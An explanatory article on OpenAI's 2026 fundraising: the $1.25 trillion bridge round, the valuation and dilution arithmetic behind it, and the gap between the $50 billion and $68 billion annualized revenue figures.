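# OpenAI's October 2026 funding round at a $1.25 trillion valuation

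## OpenAI and how it raised money before September 2026

OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, spent the autumn of 2026 trying to raise up to $30 billion from private investors. It first sought a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Bloomberg figures published on September 30 in The Straits Times' *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value* (2026). By October 22 the valuation had fallen to $1.25 trillion, according to a CNBC report that Wheatley (2026) summarized that day in *OpenAI closing on $30B 'bridge' funding round to tide it over*. By November 6 OpenAI had raised $11 billion and could still raise up to $9 billion more, according to a Bloomberg report that Deutscher (2026) relayed in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. On December 4, Forlini (2026) wrote in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly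 stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that the company was still struggling to raise the rest. Nearly all of these figures come from anonymous sources. OpenAI is privately held and does not publish full accounts.

### What OpenAI sells, and why sales do not cover the bills

OpenAI sells access to its AI models. Consumers pay a monthly subscription for fuller versions of ChatGPT, and advertisers have begun paying to reach its free users. Businesses buy ChatGPT for their staff. Software developers pay to call the models from their own programs, and programmers use Codex, an agent that writes and edits code. On February 27, 2026, OpenAI reported in *Scaling AI for everyone* that it had more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users, more than 50 million consumer subscribers and more than 9 million paying business users. Only about one in eighteen weekly users was a paying consumer, but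 answering free users also takes computing power.

Sales have still grown very fast. OpenAI (2026) wrote on March 31 that it had reached $1 billion of revenue within a year of launching ChatGPT, $1 billion a quarter by the end of 2024, and $2 billion a month by then. Monthly revenue thus rose roughly sixfold in the fifteen months after the end of 2024.

OpenAI cannot fund itself from sales, as most companies with its revenue could, because its largest costs come before the revenue they are supposed to produce. It has to train a model before it can sell it, and it has to reserve chips and data centers for customers it does not have yet. In February it told investors that it aimed to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030, a CNBC figure that also appears in 凤凰网's *OpenAI拟融资至多300亿美元，投前估值1.25万亿美元，阿联酋投资者与Coatue领投* (2026). At $2 billion a month, $600 billion is 25 years of sales. The plan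 works only if revenue grows several times over, and until then OpenAI needs outside money to cover the difference.

OpenAI justifies this spending by arguing that more computing power gives better models, which give better products, which bring in customers whose money buys more computing power. This may well be right, but the timing is a problem because contracts fix the bills years ahead and customers can leave for a rival next month. In August, Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses*, put the company's total funding to date at around $180 billion and warned that the shares of suppliers such as Nvidia and Oracle could plunge if OpenAI failed to meet its obligations.

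OpenAI could borrow to cover the gap, but lenders want interest and repayment on fixed dates, which is difficult for a loss-making company. In March it had a credit line of about $4.7 billion with a group of banks and had drawn none of it. Money raised by selling shares never has to be repaid, but the existing owners end up with a smaller part of the company.

### How a private company sells shares

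OpenAI's shares do not trade on a stock exchange, so the company and its investors have to agree on a share price. They start with the pre-money valuation, which is what they agree the whole company is worth before the new investment. Dividing that by the number of existing shares gives the price of each new share. The post-money valuation is the pre-money valuation plus the new investment.

If a company has 100 shares and a pre-money valuation of $100 million, each share costs $1 million. An investor who puts in $25 million gets 25 new shares. The post-money valuation is then $125 million, and the investor owns 25 of the 125 shares, or 20%. In general, new investors who put in *I* at a pre-money valuation of *P* own *I* / (*P* + *I*) of the company afterwards.

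A founder who held 10 of the original 100 shares now holds 10 of 125, so the founder's stake has fallen from 10% to 8%. This fall in percentage is called dilution. At the agreed price, the stake is worth $10 million both before and after (8% of $125 million), which is why owners readily accept dilution when the price is good. Dilution hurts them when the company has to sell shares at a low price, or when the percentage itself matters, as it does in votes.

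A large funding round can have dozens of investors. Usually one lead investor negotiates the price and terms, though sometimes several do, and the others accept them or stay out. The money can arrive in stages. At the first close, the first group of investors signs and pays while the company continues to raise the rest. The $11 billion of November 2026 was a first close.

The October 2026 round was also a bridge round, meaning private funding intended to carry OpenAI to its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares on a stock market. According to 凤凰网, the $1.25 trillion valuation was pre-money, so it excludes the money raised in the round.

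Some share sales bring the company no money at all. In October 2025 current and former OpenAI staff sold $6.6 billion of shares they already owned, at a price that valued the company at $500 billion, according to Windows Central. The buyers' cash went to the staff. OpenAI issued no new shares, so nobody's stake shrank, but the sale did give later investors a price to start from. (It is easy to confuse with OpenAI's round of October 2024, which by coincidence also came to $6.6 billion but consisted of new money for the company.)

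The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026) lists the post-money valuations of the two rounds before 2026. Subtracting the money raised in each round gives its pre-money valuation, and the formula above gives the share of the company the new investors bought, if all the money arrives and buys ordinary new shares at the stated price.

| Round | New money | Pre-money valuation | Post-money valuation | New investors' share |
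|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $6.6 billion | $150.4 billion | $157 billion | 4.2% |
| March 2025 | $40 billion | $260 billion | $300 billion | 13.3% |
| February to March 2026 | $122 billion | $730 billion | $852 billion | 14.3% |

Comparing the earlier post-money valuation with the later pre-money valuation shows how much investors raised their opinion of OpenAI between two rounds. By this measure, its valuation rose from $300 billion in March 2025 to $730 billion in February 2026, about 2.4 times as much. Comparing $300 billion with the February post-money valuation of $852 billion overstates the rise, because the larger figure includes the $122 billion that the new investors put in.

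### The round of February and March 2026

During the last of these rounds, the expected post-money valuation rose while the pre-money valuation stayed at $730 billion. On February 19, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Funding on Track to Top $100 Billion in Latest Round* (2026) reported that the company's overall value, including the new funding, could exceed $850 billion, up from the $830 billion that people close to the deal had earlier expected. Investors were buying more shares at the same price, so the overall value grew by the amount of the extra cash.

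On February 27, OpenAI announced the first and by far the largest part, $110 billion at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. Amazon put in $50 billion, while the chip maker Nvidia and SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, put in $30 billion each. Tom's Hardware gave the valuation as $840 billion with the new capital included. Alongside the investments, OpenAI signed a multi-year partnership with Amazon and arranged to use 5 gigawatts of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems, 3 for running models and 2 for training them. OpenAI would therefore pay part of its money back to Amazon and Nvidia as a customer.

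Amazon initially committed $15 billion of its $50 billion. The other $35 billion depended on OpenAI either going public or reaching a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). That $35 billion is more than a quarter of the final total, so OpenAI's term "committed capital" should be read literally, as money promised but not necessarily received. Postponing the IPO can also postpone Amazon's money, unless OpenAI reaches the milestone first.

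The company had said in February that more financial investors would join, and in March they did. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Set to Raise $10 Billion From MGX, Coatue, Thrive* (2026) described the next part on March 24, about $10 billion led jointly by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Abu Dhabi's MGX, D. E. Shaw Ventures, TPG and T. Rowe Price. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, confirmed the fundraising on CNBC that day. CFO Dive quoted her as saying, "People really believed in this AI revolution."

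A week later the total was $122 billion. *OpenAI closes record $122 billion round at $852 billion valuation* (The Next Web, 2026) noted that the extra $12 billion since February came from a broader group of investors. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank account for exactly $110 billion, so the more than $3 billion that OpenAI raised from individuals through their banks must be part of the extra $12 billion, and makes up at least a quarter of it. OpenAI had not sold shares this way before. Microsoft, a longtime investor, took part again, and so did around twenty other institutions.

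Adding the full $122 billion raised to the $730 billion starting valuation gives $852 billion. If all the money arrives, the new shares make up 14.3% of the company, and an owner who held 10% beforehand holds about 8.6%, though of a much more valuable company. OpenAI valued the stake of its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, at over $180 billion at the February price.

### A slow first half, and the recovery after June

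When OpenAI closed the round, it wrote that its revenue was growing four times faster than Alphabet's and Meta's had. It also said that Codex had passed 2 million weekly users, five times as many as three months earlier.

Within a month, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had missed several monthly sales targets in 2026 and its goal of one billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). Rival AI company Anthropic was taking business from OpenAI in coding and among large companies. Semafor's *OpenAI reportedly misses key internal revenue* (2026) added that Google was taking consumers.

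The optimistic and pessimistic accounts can both be true, because a company can grow very fast and still fall behind a plan that assumed even faster growth. For OpenAI, meeting the plan matters more than the growth rate itself, since the *Journal* found that people inside the company worried that sales might not support its spending on computing.

Quarterly figures followed in August, again from unnamed people who spoke to the *Journal*. Wheatley reported revenue of $5.7 billion in the first quarter and $6.7 billion in the second, a rise of 18%. The first-quarter figure fits OpenAI's public statement of about $2 billion a month, which gives some support to the leak. Growth of 18% a quarter, if it continued, would nearly double sales in a year. But OpenAI's net loss also grew, and Anthropic's second-quarter revenue rose by more than 50%, to $11.6 billion, with a small operating profit, its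 first. Investors had invested in OpenAI as the market leader in March, but by summer it was second to Anthropic in revenue.

Senior staff left as well. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, telephoned Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, in August to end an appointment that had lasted eight months, according to The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety*. Brad Lightcap, the former chief operating officer, and Fidji Simo, whom some had seen as a possible successor to chief executive Sam Altman, had already gone. (Simo had health problems, so not every departure reflects on the business.)

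Brockman publicly acknowledged the difficult period on November 4, at a *Wall Street Journal* technology conference. *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备* (吕, 2026), written for the Chinese business news service Yicai, described the first half of the year as quite hard. OpenAI had trailed Anthropic in selling AI to businesses, and Codex had drawn limited attention. Brockman said the recovery began with the launch of the model GPT-5.6 Sol in June, and Deutscher added that the company's coding tools and ChatGPT Work, an application for office tasks, had also contributed.

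Brockman had an obvious reason to tell the story this way, since OpenAI was raising money. In August the company had told investors much the same thing without giving numbers. In October the *Financial Times* put OpenAI's annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at $50 billion at the end of September, counting only its share of partners' sales. March's $2 billion a month is $24 billion annualized. Even allowing for differences in how the two figures count sales, that is a large acceleration, and the quarterly results suggest that most of it came after June.

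Businesses also came to supply a larger share of revenue. Their share was a little over 40% in March, when OpenAI expected it to match consumers' share by the end of the year, and more than half by early November. Part of that shift may reflect weakness among consumers, since ChatGPT's growth had stalled by August, according to Wheatley. The acceleration in revenue did not last through the autumn. At the end of November, annualized revenue was still roughly $50 billion, about 20% below what the company had expected, Forlini reported, citing the *Journal*.

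By late summer, however, OpenAI had better sales to show investors than in the spring, and it had a new reason to want cash. When the March round closed, observers had assumed that the $122 billion would last until the IPO, for which OpenAI filed confidentially in June. In August, Friar told employees that the company would be public in 2027, so the March money had to last longer than expected.

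## How the round unfolded, from the first offers to the first $11 billion

The *Financial Times*, The Information, Bloomberg, CNBC, the *Wall Street Journal* and Reuters did nearly all the original reporting on the round. Most other outlets repeated their reports, so ten articles with the same figure may all rely on one anonymous source. OpenAI declined to comment when Bloomberg asked in October and again in November.

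### September: the first offers and a higher price

The talks began in September, when investors approached OpenAI and proposed investing more money, according to CNBC reporting that 凤凰网 summarized the following month. This account makes OpenAI look good, because a company can charge more for its shares when investors are pursuing it than when it needs cash. The account is also plausible, because Altman had recently said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, so anyone who wanted new shares before 2027 would have to buy them privately.

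The first valuation reported in the press was $1.2 trillion. On September 16, Hilotin, in *OpenAI targets mind-boggling $1.2 trillion valuation in shock new funding talks*, relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI was holding early discussions with major investors at about that level. The Information's *OpenAI’s Next Round* put the figure at $1.2 trillion "or more" that week. Reuters attributed its own story to the *Financial Times*, so the figure came from two newsrooms, not three, although Hilotin counted the Reuters story as independent confirmation. It is unclear whether the $1.2 trillion included the new money.

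Two weeks later, at the end of September, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI wanted to raise $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, $200 billion above the earlier figure. It later described the original plan as at least $30 billion. Perhaps investors had offered a valuation of roughly $1.2 trillion and OpenAI had asked for $1.4 trillion. That is a guess, but it fits what Bloomberg reported next.

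### October: OpenAI gives way on price, then on size

On October 5 Bloomberg reported that funds from the United Arab Emirates (UAE), including Abu Dhabi's MGX, were discussing a joint investment of up to $10 billion, and that the American asset manager BlackRock was also in talks. It also reported that the University of California's endowment and two existing investors, Thrive Capital and Andreessen Horowitz, had held talks. *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that OpenAI had, unusually, set the $1.4 trillion price itself and had no lead investor.

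The round had no lead investor to test the price first, so each investor had to decide alone whether a $1.4 trillion valuation was reasonable. A company can sell shares this way when investors want more shares than it plans to issue. OpenAI had some reason to think demand was that high, because its March round had grown without a price cut.

No investor had signed anything at this stage. Even if the UAE funds had put in the full $10 billion, OpenAI would have needed twice that amount from other investors. Three days later, the *Financial Times* published a report on OpenAI's revenue that made the valuation harder to defend.

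The price fell on Thursday, October 22. CNBC was first to report that OpenAI was close to raising up to $30 billion at $1.25 trillion. Its anonymous sources said that UAE investors and the investment firm Coatue were leading the round. That day OpenAI told investors it wanted signatures by the end of the following week.

The *Financial Times* had the strongest evidence because it had seen documents. It reported that some investors had objected to the higher price, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*. Bloomberg put the cut at $150 billion, or about 11%. It was slightly more cautious than CNBC about who was leading the round, reporting that Coatue was still in talks to co-lead.

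Within seventeen days, OpenAI had gone from a fixed price with no lead investor to a lower price with two leads, or nearly two. The leads may have negotiated the cut, which would fit the order of events, but the *Financial Times* attributed the pressure only to "some investors", who may have been other firms.

The amount had also changed, though less visibly. Bloomberg described $30 billion as the minimum in the September plan, but by October 22 it was the maximum, and CNBC reported that OpenAI was still settling the final size. Headlines that said OpenAI was "closing on" or "nearing" $30 billion overstated the reporting. International Business Times' *OpenAI Nears $30 Billion Funding Round* (2026) was more careful, explaining that the timetable covered investors' commitments and did not establish when the deal would close.

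An investor in a funding round first names an amount it expects to put in, which it can usually change without penalty. It then signs an agreement, and finally it pays. On October 22, most of the $30 billion was apparently still at the first stage.

By Friday, October 30, the day of the deadline, some investors had reduced their planned amounts as AI shares fell, and OpenAI had cut its target to about $20 billion, according to people with knowledge of the matter cited by the *Financial Times*. The first close would probably bring in less than that. *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026) also relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had raised less than half of the original $30 billion. CNBC confirmed the lower target on Saturday. A person familiar with the deal said that the round remained open and its terms could still change, according to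 HedgeCo.Net's *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026).

On October 30 OpenAI cut the size of the round by a third and kept the price, after lowering the price by about a tenth and keeping the maximum size on October 22. One likely reason is that a second price cut would have reopened the terms for everyone who had already agreed to a $1.25 trillion valuation, while with a smaller round OpenAI would lose only the money of investors who were pulling back anyway. A lower price would also have become the new reference point for the IPO.

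Reuters had reported that OpenAI wanted to finish the round before Anthropic's shares started trading, because the two companies draw on similar investors. Anthropic had made its IPO filing public on Monday, October 26. now財經's *OpenAI融資目標據報削100億美元*, a Chinese-language summary of the *Financial Times* report, listed Anthropic's approaching IPO and the fall in AI shares as reasons OpenAI found it harder to secure commitments.

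### November 6: the first $11 billion

On Friday, November 6, a week after the deadline, Bloomberg reported the first close. People familiar with the matter said OpenAI had received about $11 billion by that day. One of them expected the rest within a few weeks, for a total of up to $20 billion, according to 凤凰网's *消息称OpenAI完成110亿美元首期新融资 估值1.25万亿美元* (2026).

Later the same day, Reuters reported in *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) that a source familiar with the matter had confirmed that OpenAI had closed on $11 billion. Two investors described the original target and named two participants. Of all the amounts reported, $11 billion is the best supported, because two newsrooms reported it on the same day from their own sources and it refers to money that had already moved. The larger figures from the previous two months referred to intended funding.

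The $11 billion was 37% of the original $30 billion target and 55% of the reduced one. It bought about 0.9% of the company at a pre-money valuation of $1.25 trillion. If OpenAI had raised $30 billion at $1.4 trillion, the new investors would have owned 2.1%. Existing owners gave up less of OpenAI than they might have expected in September, but the company had $19 billion less to spend.

On November 2, HedgeCo.Net had already reported that about $11 billion was secured. If that is right, the investors who had agreed by the October 30 deadline paid during the following week, and few others joined them. The figure also fits the *Journal*'s "less than half" of $30 billion, or under $15 billion.

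### The other $9 billion

The rest of the funding had not arrived by early December, although the Bloomberg source had expected it within weeks in November. On December 1, the *Financial Times* reported on the round again, citing six people familiar with the fundraising. OpenAI still had about $11 billion, was struggling to attract the remaining commitments and had given investors more time to join, according to *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026).

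Anthropic, meanwhile, had gone public in November, so OpenAI missed its aim of finishing first. (Secondhand reports need some care here. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*, gives the amount Anthropic raised as $81 billion, while Faisal gives more than $100 billion, although both were summarizing the same *Financial Times* reporting.)

OpenAI made waiting attractive by extending the deadline without lowering the price. An investor who hesitated on October 30 could still buy at $1.25 trillion in December, after seeing how the stock market valued OpenAI's closest competitor. Investors therefore had little reason to sign early unless they expected the round to fill up. That expectation was reasonable in October but much less so by December, after two cuts and an extension.

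CNBC, Bloomberg and the *Financial Times* had all described $20 billion as an upper limit at some point, with phrases such as "up to". OpenAI could therefore raise little or none of the remaining $9 billion, ending the round at $13 billion or even $11 billion, without any investor having broken a contract. Some investors may also have signed and not yet paid, in which case OpenAI had secured more than $11 billion. The *Financial Times* report makes this unlikely for any large sum, since OpenAI would probably not have extended the period if it had most of the signatures.

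OpenAI had hoped to raise part of the money from individuals. The *Financial Times* reported on October 30 that wealthy people would be able to buy in later at the same $1.25 trillion valuation. HedgeCo.Net added that OpenAI would approach family offices, which manage the fortunes of rich families. On November 6, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was working with investment banks to reach wealthy individuals and ordinary retail investors.

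A similar sale in March raised about $3 billion, only about 2.5% of that round, so its success hardly mattered. The same amount would have been 15% of a $20 billion round and a third of the missing $9 billion, so a sale was now one of the main ways to reach the target.

The only evidence of demand in the December reports suggests that it was weak. A financial adviser told the *Financial Times* that no wealthy client had shown interest in the round, and that there had been "lots of arm twisting" with existing investors. This is one adviser with an unknown number of clients, and someone who advises wealthy individuals may know little about how OpenAI dealt with its large shareholders. The clients' lack of interest would be understandable, though, because by December they could trade Anthropic's shares on the stock market, while OpenAI was offering shares with no public market at a price that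 large institutions were already refusing. The early December reports describe no completed sale to individuals.

### Where the reports disagree

The table lists each step with the newsroom that first reported it. Where another outlet relayed the report, the table names that too.

| Date (2026) | Amount | Valuation | State of the deal | First reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 16 | no figure | about $1.2 trillion | early talks | *Financial Times*, via Hilotin |
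| September 30 | $30 billion or more | $1.4 trillion | OpenAI's asking price | Bloomberg |
| October 5 | $30 billion | $1.4 trillion | talks with UAE funds and BlackRock, no lead | Bloomberg, via Stanciuc |
| October 22 | up to $30 billion | $1.25 trillion | signatures wanted by October 30 | CNBC, via Dina |
| October 30 | about $20 billion | $1.25 trillion | some investors reduce their amounts | *Financial Times*, via Dina |
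| November 6 | $11 billion | $1.25 trillion | paid | Bloomberg, via 凤凰网 |
| December 1 | $11 billion of up to $20 billion | $1.25 trillion | remainder still open | *Financial Times*, via Faisal |

Accounts differ most on the valuation OpenAI first sought. Bloomberg and the *Financial Times* reported $1.4 trillion, but the two investors who spoke to Reuters in November remembered $1.5 trillion. The final valuation of $1.25 trillion was $150 billion below the lower figure and $250 billion (about 17%) below the higher one.

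OpenAI may have mentioned $1.5 trillion to some investors in the first conversations. That would fit the December *Financial Times* report, which both Faisal and The News International's *OpenAI's struggles come to the surface* (2026) relay as a valuation of "at least" $1.4 trillion. The investors may also have rounded up. Mixing up pre-money and post-money valuations is a common cause of such differences, but it cannot explain this one, because adding $30 billion to $1.4 trillion gives only $1.43 trillion.

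The evidence is stronger that OpenAI presented a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Bloomberg reported that figure during the talks and reported a few days later that OpenAI was treating it as fixed, whereas the investors Reuters cited were recalling the talks in November.

However, the final $1.25 trillion valuation is about 4% above the $1.2 trillion first reported in mid-September, which seems to be the valuation at which the talks started. OpenAI failed to get the valuation it asked for, and it also raised less money than it sought.

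The reports also disagree on a smaller point, whether the $1.25 trillion includes the new money. CNBC's sources said it did not, but HedgeCo.Net wrote that the *Financial Times* had given it as a post-money figure. If the round raised $20 billion, CNBC's version implies a post-money valuation of $1.27 trillion, while HedgeCo.Net's implies a pre-money valuation of $1.23 trillion. The difference matters little to new investors, who would own 1.57% of the company under CNBC's version and 1.6% under HedgeCo.Net's. CNBC's version is safer to use because it came directly from people who knew the terms, while HedgeCo.Net was summarizing another outlet.

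The reports also differ on who invested in the first $11 billion. Bloomberg's sources named Coatue and the asset manager T. Rowe Price as investors in the first close, and listed SoftBank, Sequoia Capital, Founders Fund and Andreessen Horowitz as other investors in the round. The two investors who spoke to Reuters said that SoftBank and MGX had participated "in the funding", which could mean the first close or the whole round.

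MGX and its UAE partners were supposed to be the largest backers. If they had yet to pay most of their money on November 6, part of the missing $9 billion was just late. If they had already paid, OpenAI had to raise nearly all of the remainder from investors who had so far stayed out or cut their planned amounts. The difficulties the *Financial Times* described in December make the second possibility more likely but do not prove it.

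## Why OpenAI's revenue was $50 billion by one count and $68 billion by another

On October 8, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue had been approaching $50 billion at the end of September. AI shares fell that day. OpenAI was asking investors to accept a $1.4 trillion valuation at the time. Nine days earlier, Axios had reported annualized revenue of almost $70 billion (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*). *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026) gave that earlier figure as $68 billion.

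Both figures describe OpenAI's revenue in the same month. No report has said that its sales fell, although the lower figure made it look as if OpenAI had reduced its revenue by about $20 billion. Most newsrooms attribute the gap to accounting. They say that $50 billion is net revenue, which includes only OpenAI's own share of sales made through partners, and that $68 to $70 billion is gross revenue, which includes everything customers paid. That explanation is probably incomplete. The published numbers also fit a simpler explanation, that somebody applied a growth rate to the wrong starting figure.

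### How four weeks of sales become a year's revenue

OpenAI calculates annualized revenue by multiplying its last four weeks' revenue by 12, as Muppidi, in *Sources*, reported for The Information. (Twelve times four weeks is only 48 weeks, so the result is almost 8% lower than a full year at the same pace.)

OpenAI earned different kinds of income in those four weeks. A person who pays $20 a month for ChatGPT adds $240 to annualized revenue and will probably still be paying next month. Developers and many businesses pay for what they use, which is harder to predict. A company that spends $10,000 on a single large job adds $120,000, even if it never runs another. Axios's September headline used the term "annual recurring revenue". Software companies usually keep that term for subscriptions under contract, so it makes OpenAI's income sound steadier than it is.

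A growing company's annualized revenue is well above its revenue for the past year. OpenAI's revenue for 2025 was $13.07 billion, according to audited documents that Quartz (2026) described. Its annualized revenue at the end of the year was $21.4 billion, according to The Information. Both numbers can be right, because the first includes lower sales early in the year and the second is based only on the last few weeks.

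The faster a company grows, the more its annualized revenue exceeds its actual revenue for the year. Anthropic's actual revenue in 2025 was nearly $4.6 billion, according to Mills, who cited a Reuters account of its IPO prospectus. Its annualized revenue at the end of the year was roughly $9.5 billion, based on figures from The Information. That is about twice its actual revenue, compared with 1.6 times for OpenAI. Using annualized revenue therefore makes Anthropic look larger relative to OpenAI, even before accounting for how the two companies treat partner sales.

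### Who counts as the seller

When a company sells through someone else, it has to decide how much of the customer's payment to count as its own revenue. Under ASC 606, the US accounting standard for revenue, this depends on who controls the product or service before the customer receives it. The company that controls it is the principal and records the full price. A company that merely arranges for someone else to supply the customer is an agent and records only its fee. Signs of control include responsibility for delivering the product, freedom to set the price, and the risk of being left with unsold stock.

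For example, a shop that buys a coat for $60 and sells it for $100 is a principal, with $100 of revenue and $60 of costs. A website that passes the order to the shop for a $10 commission is an agent, with $10 of revenue.

When an AI model is sold through a cloud service, it isn't always clear which company counts as the seller. Suppose a business pays Amazon's cloud service $100 to use Claude, Anthropic's model. Amazon bills the customer and runs the computers, while Anthropic supplies the model. Anthropic considers itself the principal (the seller, rather than an agent for the seller), so it records the full $100 as revenue and lists Amazon's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its share of certain partner sales. In Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), accounting professor Francine McKenna said that two companies with the same business model can reach different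 conclusions about how to record such sales. The choice depends largely on their contracts and on the case they make to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator.

Anthropic pays cloud partners about 16% of every dollar it earns through them, according to a Reuters analysis reported in KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*. On the $100 sale, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and a $16 expense, leaving $84. If OpenAI made the same sale on the same terms, it would record $84 of revenue and keep all of it. Gross accounting makes a company look bigger and its profit margin thinner, but it brings in no extra cash. Both methods comply with US accounting rules (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*).

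The choice matters fairly little for Anthropic. A source familiar with its finances told Axios that net accounting would reduce its revenue by about 6 to 10%. The Reuters analysis implies a similar reduction, since partner sales made up half of Anthropic's revenue last year and 16% of half is 8%. Anthropic's annualized revenue of $65 billion in July would then be about $60 billion on a net basis.

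For OpenAI, the same change of method supposedly turns $50 billion into $68 or $70 billion, an increase of 36 to 40%. This is hard to believe if its partners keep about 16% of their sales. To keep $18 billion, they would have to sell more than $110 billion of OpenAI's services a year, over twice the company's net revenue.

The gross figure could still be that large if it includes sales from which OpenAI records little or no revenue. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models to its Azure cloud customers, and OpenAI used to receive a share of that money. *OpenAI revenue gap came from 'OpenAI's own investors'* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped receiving this share around April, when the two companies changed their commercial agreement. According to Reuters, OpenAI also leaves out partner sales through Amazon's and Google's clouds.

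Azure sales may well be large even if OpenAI's cut of them is a small part of its revenue. The Information reported that this cut supplied 5% of OpenAI's annualized revenue when the total was $3.4 billion. If OpenAI was keeping a fifth of each sale (a share invented for illustration), Azure customers were spending the equivalent of a quarter of OpenAI's revenue. None of the reports on the $70 billion figure breaks it down by partner, so outsiders can't check whether such sales had reached $20 billion a year by September 2026.

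Even if they had, OpenAI probably couldn't count them under Anthropic's method. Anthropic records the full price of sales from which it keeps about 84%, whereas OpenAI receives nothing from Azure's sales and could hardly claim to be the principal in them. Adding those sales would show how much customers spend on OpenAI's models, which investors might want to know, but it would be hard to justify calling the total OpenAI's revenue.

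### Who supplied the $70 billion figure

The *Financial Times* traced the figure to "attempts by OpenAI's own investors to produce a direct comparison" with Anthropic. According to Dina, a source familiar with the documents told CNN that the figure had not come from OpenAI. Bloomberg also attributed it to investors who had applied Anthropic's method to OpenAI, according to a summary in *OpenAI年化收入剑指700亿美元，企业业务成引擎* (杨, 2026).

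Reuters, however, reported that OpenAI itself had indicated to investors, at a separate event, that its annualized revenue for September was approaching $70 billion. Mills wrote on October 8 that the figure came from information shared with investors, but did not identify who had shared it. Mills's sources described an effort to "gross up" OpenAI's revenue because investors wanted figures they could compare directly.

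A person with knowledge of the communications told The Information that the earlier reports stemmed from a single unnamed investor's estimate. The investor made it after chief financial officer Sarah Friar said that annualized revenue had grown 70% from the end of June to the end of September.

The $68 billion figure probably came from applying the quarter's 70% growth to $40 billion, the last widely published revenue figure. That would be a mistake, because the $40 billion described the middle of August, when half the quarter's growth had already happened. Sacra, which researches private companies, put growth from the start of the quarter to mid-August at 35%, and multiplying $40 billion by 1.7 counts that growth twice. Dividing 1.70 by 1.35 leaves about 26% growth after mid-August, which brings $40 billion to roughly $50 billion, the figure OpenAI gave its investors.

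No newsroom has reported this mistake, and the gross revenue explanation has more sources behind it. The two explanations may also be connected. A person familiar with the $40 billion figure later told The Information that it included the kind of Azure revenue that OpenAI had stopped receiving around April. An investor who wanted to imitate Anthropic's method could therefore have thought that figure a suitable starting point. Still, the gross revenue explanation requires about $20 billion in partner sales that no one has documented, while the growth-rate explanation requires only numbers that the press had already reported.

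It might also explain why Reuters disagreed with the others. If Friar gave investors a growth rate and let them work out the revenue, one of them could truthfully say that OpenAI had indicated nearly $70 billion, and another that OpenAI had never used the number.

(Wheatley's October article dates the $68 billion figure to August, but this seems to be an error. Semafor's *OpenAI annual revenue set to top $40 billion* (2026) and PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026) both gave the lower number on August 14. Reports of nearly $70 billion began with Axios on September 29.)

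### Checking the $50 billion against quarterly sales

The $50 billion figure is also unaudited and comes from anonymous sources, so it needs checking. Wheatley reported that OpenAI told investors its annualized revenue had grown 77% during the third quarter, slightly more than Friar's figure of 70%. Dividing $50 billion by 1.77 gives annualized revenue of about $28 billion at the end of June.

OpenAI's second-quarter sales of $6.7 billion equal an annual rate of $26.8 billion. That rate is an average for the quarter, and a growing company should end the quarter slightly above its average, so a starting figure of $28 billion fits well. A starting figure of $40 billion is too high because it would imply quarterly sales of about $10 billion.

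Steady growth from $28 billion to $50 billion gives an average of about $38 billion over the third quarter, and a quarter of that is $9.5 billion. Correcting for the 48-week year raises the quarterly estimate to about $10.3 billion. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, up nearly 50% from the second, according to *曝 OpenAI 今年 Q4 营收未能跟上内部目标* (杨, 2026). That figure lies between the two estimates.

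The 77% growth occurred within a single quarter, not over a year as some reports say. Growth of 77% over a year would mean that annualized revenue was $28 billion in September 2025, but The Information put it at $21.4 billion three months later. Bloomberg also reported that third-quarter revenue was nearly three times that of a year earlier, which is growth of almost 200%.

Revenue from businesses grew faster, by 107% over the same three months. If businesses supplied about 45% of revenue at the end of June, they supplied about 53% at the end of September, which is consistent with OpenAI's statement in November that their share had passed half. On that assumption, consumer revenue grew by a little over 50%, so consumers also contributed to the acceleration.

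| Date the figure describes | Annualized revenue | What it includes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $21.4 billion | OpenAI's own count | The Information |
| End of February 2026 | over $25 billion | OpenAI's own count | The Information |
| End of June 2026 | about $28 billion | net revenue | calculated from 77% growth |
| Mid-August 2026 | over $40 billion | also some former Azure revenue | Bloomberg and The Information, via Dina |
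| End of September 2026 | almost $70 billion | gross revenue, or one investor's estimate | Mills |
| End of September 2026 | about $50 billion | net revenue | *Financial Times*, via Wheatley |

Without the $70 billion figure, the table shows revenue rising at every step. Headlines on October 8 accurately described OpenAI's revenue as lower than previously reported, but its sales had just grown faster than in any other quarter of the year.

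### Did the larger figure mislead investors?

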